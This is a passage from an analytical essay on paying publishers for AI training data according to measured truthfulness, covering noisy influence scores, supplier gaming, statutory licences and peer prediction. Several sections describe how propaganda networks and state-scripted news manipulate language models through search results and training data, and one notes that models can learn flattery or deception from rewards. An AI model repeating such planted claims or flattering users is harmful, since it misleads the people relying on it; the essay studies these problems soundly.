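These precautions work best for questions with an agreed answer. Even then, the choice of test matters, as it did when the Mímir newspapers raised general performance but lowered the fairness and truthfulness score. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model initially answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After further training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, it answered no and cited the country's "people's democracy". A test could include that question, but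 many misleading answers are harder to mark because they contain no false statement. For example, an answer might praise a leader's real achievements and leave out the arrests. Whoever wrote the answer key for contested political questions would also decide which publishers earn money.

### How often the ranking would be wrong

Suppose one publisher truly adds 2 points to a model's truthfulness score and another adds 1 point. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the two measured scores then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.24, so

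P(wrong order) = Φ(−1 ÷ 4.24) ≈ 41%,

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The ranking is only a little better than a coin toss. Averaging 16 independent measurements of each publisher cuts the standard deviation of each score to 0.75 and the chance of a wrong order to about 17%. Getting it down to 5% takes 49 measurements.

An error of 3 points is realistic. The Norwegian multiple-choice test has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A publisher's score is the difference between two such results, so its standard error would be about 3.2 points if the errors were independent. Asking both models the same questions cancels some of this error, but random variation between training runs adds more. Retraining to measure 100 publishers 16 times each would take 1,600 runs and cost $4.4 billion at the price of an Olmo 3 run. Small proxy models would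 cost far less, but might rank the publishers differently than full-size models would.

The best defence of paying in proportion to the measured score is that random errors cancel out over many payments, so the better publisher earns twice as much as the worse one in the long run, even if some rankings are wrong. This works only if publishers pay the developer whenever their measured score is negative. Few would sign such a contract, and the Shapley Royalty Share sets negative values to zero. With that rule and an error of 3 points, the better publisher is paid for 2.45 points on average, the worse one for 1.76, and one that adds nothing for 1.20. A supplier could therefore make money by registering many worthless websites and being paid for those that score above zero by chance.

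Averaging also does not remove errors that always favour the same publisher. Suppose the worse publisher's house style resembles the test's correct answers, which adds 1.5 points to its score every time. It then ranks first 55% of the time with one measurement and 68% of the time when 16 are averaged. Schoenegger and Roth found that attribution methods agree much better within a family than across families. Random noise alone would not produce this pattern, which suggests that such errors are common.

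### Other ways to raise a score

A careful buyer could deal only with registered companies, keep its test questions secret, delete copies before training and write penalties for manipulation into its contracts. These steps would stop the crudest cheating, but Burnat and Davidson's theorem rules out a payment scheme that gives every name its exact Shapley value and never rewards suppliers for splitting their data among several names. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) adds that a biased test set can lead suppliers to bias their data in the same direction. The model would then learn the test's mistakes even though the suppliers had responded to the incentive as intended.

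All of these safeguards assume that suppliers want to be paid. Some publishers already write for AI models without payment because they want to change what the models tell people. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), its sites, about 150 in total, republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

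### Propaganda that reaches chatbots through search

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as an attack on training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages they find by searching.

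Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. Working from two countries, they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeated each question, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. Almost all the citations were in answers to questions about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories. They attribute the results to "data voids", topics that reliable publishers have not covered, rather than to a successful campaign to influence the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that flagged the claims as disinformation.

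The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose, or create one by inventing an event. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this by asking only about such topics, for example whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village that it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of answers. Many of these answers included a warning or named the source, but about 20% of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's presented the claim as true. These percentages apply to questions chosen to elicit such claims, so they don't conflict with the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues. Neither study shows how often ordinary users receive propaganda.

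The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected them in some way. flyingpenguin objects in *Haversack of RAG* that the questions were leading and that the study does not prove the organisation built its pages to deceive AI. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Bloomberg investigation, provides better evidence of intent in another case. It describes internal documents from a sanctioned Russian agency, including a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and intended to influence both search engines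 and chatbots.

The speed of an effect can show whether it came from search or training. *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published a fake ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, far too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on it, so despite the source's title, the effect came from search.

A payment based on influence during training would not address these cases. Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much either. In GDI's test, excluding a list of 191 sites removed them almost completely from Claude's search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claims hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34, too few to show a difference), possibly because the same claims appear elsewhere. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine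 languages. A list of propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such material too.

### Propaganda in training data

The Pravda network has also reached the archives that developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of an archive with billions of pages, and developers filter the archive before training. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the pages, because the training data for Llama 3.1, the large open model it used, was collected before most of them existed.

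Older material gave mixed results. When DFRLab supplied the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. The archive held at least 17 copies of that article. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive contained nearly 10,000 of its pages. Even a perfect reproduction shows only that the model memorised the text, since a model can reproduce an article and still reject its claims when asked about them.

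The strongest evidence of influence through training concerns Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long overlaps with articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was up to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions.

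They then further trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other web text. Each time, they followed this with standard English-language fine-tuning. All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Because the other state-controlled news covered the same events, the extra effect probably came from how the scripted articles described them.

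The experiment shares some limitations with Mímir's source-tuned models. The articles came at the end of training, in a model with little other Chinese text to balance them, so their effect in ordinary pretraining could be much smaller. For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. On the study's website, Waight and colleagues report that nine annotators, who did not know the purpose of each answer's language condition, compared answers to the same political questions and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also gave answers more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Cultural differences could explain part of both results.

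These findings complicate any scheme that scores sources. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other websites that had copied or quoted the text, so a low score for the state newspaper would leave most of its influence in place. A developer can refuse to train on particular sites, as *TildeOpen LLM* did with the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites. To find the copies, though, it would have to examine individual documents.

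### Whether buyers would pay for truth

Some buyers have reason to want accurate models. A hospital could harm patients if its AI medical assistant repeats a myth about antibiotics, and a bank or law firm might pay extra for fewer mistakes. Developers that sell to such customers could share some of that extra money with the publishers whose data reduced the errors.

In deals so far, buyers have mostly paid for access and use. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) summarises an Open Markets Institute report which argues that publishers' work also contributes to training and to the credibility of answers, and that payments focused on retrieval don't cover these contributions. The market has no agreed method for valuing any of them.

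A developer may also gain much less from accuracy than its users do. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites an estimate that AI was worth about $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid, when the industry's revenue was $7 billion. The industry is much larger now, but the point holds if users still receive most of the benefit. If an improvement worth $10 million to the public brought the developer only $1 million, the developer would not pay publishers more than $1 million for it. Accuracy might even lose the developer money if customers prefer a model that agrees with them.

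Developers can also reduce errors more cheaply by filtering out bad sources, training the model to say "I don't know", or having it search for an answer. If several publishers offer the same fact, the developer can buy it from the cheapest. A truthfulness market is therefore most likely to work in fields where mistakes are expensive and few sources have the right information.

### Whether licensed text determines honesty

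Training text affects more than a model's knowledge. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* changed how often models chose misaligned actions by changing the text about AI in their training data, and the effect of the Chinese articles persisted after fine-tuning. If such effects are common, paying for better text could influence a model's character as well as its knowledge.

There is also a good argument that licensing would correct a growing imbalance in the free text on the web. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state-funded or state-run media from the datasets that developers use for training. Some of these outlets, such as the BBC, are editorially independent, while others, such as RT, are government-controlled. In English web crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in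 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets blocking web crawlers.

State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the figures shows that the share from controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while the share from independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. The imbalance therefore results mostly from the loss of independent reporting. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) similarly warns that blocking by news publishers may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content. The danger is greatest in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual dataset, more than half of them from controlled outlets.

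Paying independent publishers could bring their text back, which is probably the best argument for licensing on grounds of truthfulness. But a flat fee would work just as well, without the need to score publishers.

Paying for truthful sources may not make a model more honest, because a model can learn to deceive from the rewards it receives after pretraining. Results from Ren and colleagues suggest that better knowledge does not by itself stop a model from lying. If raters reward flattery, a developer could license every accurate newspaper and still produce a model that flatters users. To change that behaviour, the developer would have to spend the money on better ratings and training tasks.

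### Who would earn too little

A publisher of rare facts would usually earn nothing, even if the scores were perfect. Suppose a local newspaper is the only source for 500 facts in a field with 100 million, and the developer tests the model on 10,000 facts chosen at random. The test would include an average of 0.05 of the newspaper's facts, and about 95% of such tests would include none. The newspaper would get the right payment on average, but the payments would be too rare to reliably cover a reporter's salary. Price notes that local newspapers, ethnic media and non-English publishers are already largely absent from the licensing market, so a truthfulness market could leave out the same publishers for another reason.

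Sources that confirm others' reports would also do badly, because they would earn no more than a copier under either leave-one-out or Shapley values. A newspaper that spent a month checking a rival's story and found it correct would have been better off copying it. Over time, fewer newspapers would check, and errors in the original reports would become more common.

Novels are not presented as fact and could easily receive a negative value. Setting negative values to zero would keep novelists from owing money but would not pay them for the use of their books. A market that pays for truthfulness therefore needs a separate budget for fiction, or it will discourage novelists from licensing their work.

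### Other ways to pay

Other payment rules avoid some of these problems, though none changes what a model learns from its rewards.

| Payment rule | Does payment depend on truth? | How hard is it to measure? | Easiest way for a supplier to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No | Nothing to measure after signing | Exaggerate the archive's quality beforehand |
| Audit of the source's own accuracy | Yes, but not on its effect on the model | Fairly easy for checkable claims | Publish many trivial truths |
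| Retraining without the whole source | Only if the test measures truth | Expensive, with large random errors | Tailor text to the test |
| Statutory licence | No | Easy if it counts works or uses | Publish more text |
| Peer prediction | Only if other suppliers are honest and independent | Requires a statistical model of the data | Coordinate with other suppliers |

An accuracy audit can rank sources much more reliably than an influence score. Suppose 4% of one newspaper's claims are false and 8% of another's are. If fact-checkers examine 400 random claims from each, they will rank the two in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. The buyer could pay a flat fee with a bonus for accuracy, which would reward a local newspaper or a careful confirmation of earlier reporting as much as a famous scoop. The audit would not show whether the model learned anything from a source, and it would miss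 articles that mislead without stating a falsehood. Automating the audit is also difficult. On the search results that Tonneau and colleagues collected, the best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73 at spotting support for propaganda, where 1 is perfect, and smaller models often mistook an article about a claim for one that endorsed it.

Retraining without a whole publisher measures the right effect, but the ranking example applies to it in full, because every retraining run is noisy.

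#### Statutory licences

Under a statutory licence, developers may train on all published works without permission but must pay a royalty set by a public authority. Compulsory payment solves the problem of unwilling buyers. Peukert compares this policy with others in an economic model. With one set of illustrative numbers, the total benefit to society is $98.8 billion a year under a statutory licence, $84.6 billion if developers negotiate with rights holders as equals, $79.8 billion if developers may use everything for free, and $73.9 billion if use is free but owners can opt out. Peukert stresses that these figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

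Creators might be less enthusiastic, because the royalty in this calculation is just large enough to keep them producing new work. They receive about $2.2 billion and spend nearly all of it on the extra production. Under negotiated licences, they would keep about $32.2 billion.

Truth does not appear in the model. The value of an AI system is

σ^γ × stock of works × μ^*m*,

where σ is the share of works available for training and μ measures whether enough new works arrive to replace outdated ones. The exponents γ and *m* set how much missing or outdated works matter. If γ is 2 and owners withdraw a tenth of all works, the value falls by 19%, whether the missing works are medical journals or rumour sites. Peukert acknowledges that the link between data and value is poorly understood and suggests that regulators encourage experiments that remove or add particular kinds of data. Until someone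 does this for truthfulness, a statutory licence can bring accurate publishers back into the training data, but it would pay inaccurate ones on the same terms.

#### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who published it in 2005. The buyer compares each supplier's report with the others' and pays more when they share information. Chen and colleagues apply this to datasets. They pay each supplier according to the mutual information between its data and everyone else's, which measures how much one tells you about the other. For two datasets, *D*₁ and *D*₂, the calculation starts from

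PMI = Σ *p*(θ | *D*₁) *p*(θ | *D*₂) ÷ *p*(θ),

where θ is the unknown fact and the sum covers its possible values.

For example, suppose a treatment is equally likely to work or not, and two clinics each run a trial that gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If their verdicts agree, the PMI is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 1.36, and if they disagree, it is 0.64. If the buyer pays each clinic the natural logarithm of the PMI, it receives 0.31 when the verdicts agree and loses 0.45 when they disagree. Two honest clinics agree 68% of the time, so each earns 0.07 on average. A clinic that reverses its verdict while the other stays honest agrees only 32% of the time and loses 0.21 on average. A clinic therefore earns more by reporting honestly, even though the buyer never learns whether the treatment works. In practice the buyer would adjust the payments so that no clinic has to pay for taking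 part.

The result assumes that the datasets are independent once the truth is known, that everyone accepts the same statistical model and starting probabilities, and that the buyer verifies that each supplier submits only one dataset. Even then, honesty is guaranteed to be a supplier's best choice only when the other suppliers are honest. If both clinics copy the same wrong verdict from a blog, they always agree and earn 0.31 each, more than four times what honest clinics earn on average.

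News publishers violate the independence assumption every day by using the same press agencies and copying one another. In the influenza example, a page that recommends antibiotics agrees with 499 of the other 519 pages, while a correct page agrees with only 19, so a rule that treated the pages as independent evidence would favour the myth.

Researchers have relaxed some of the other requirements. A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, does not assume shared starting probabilities. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls that assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and it uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) covers buyers who must estimate mutual information from samples. The standard measure has no unbiased estimate from a finite sample, so payments based on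 it could be wrong on average, but an alternative measure avoids this problem. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) combines incentives for honest submission with fair shares such as Shapley values.

In this research, "truthful" means that a supplier hands over its data unaltered. A website whose owners sincerely believe that antibiotics cure influenza is truthful in this sense when it submits its pages as they are. The payment also depends on what suppliers' data have in common, so a newspaper with a true and exclusive story would earn nothing for it unless the story helped to predict what others had reported.
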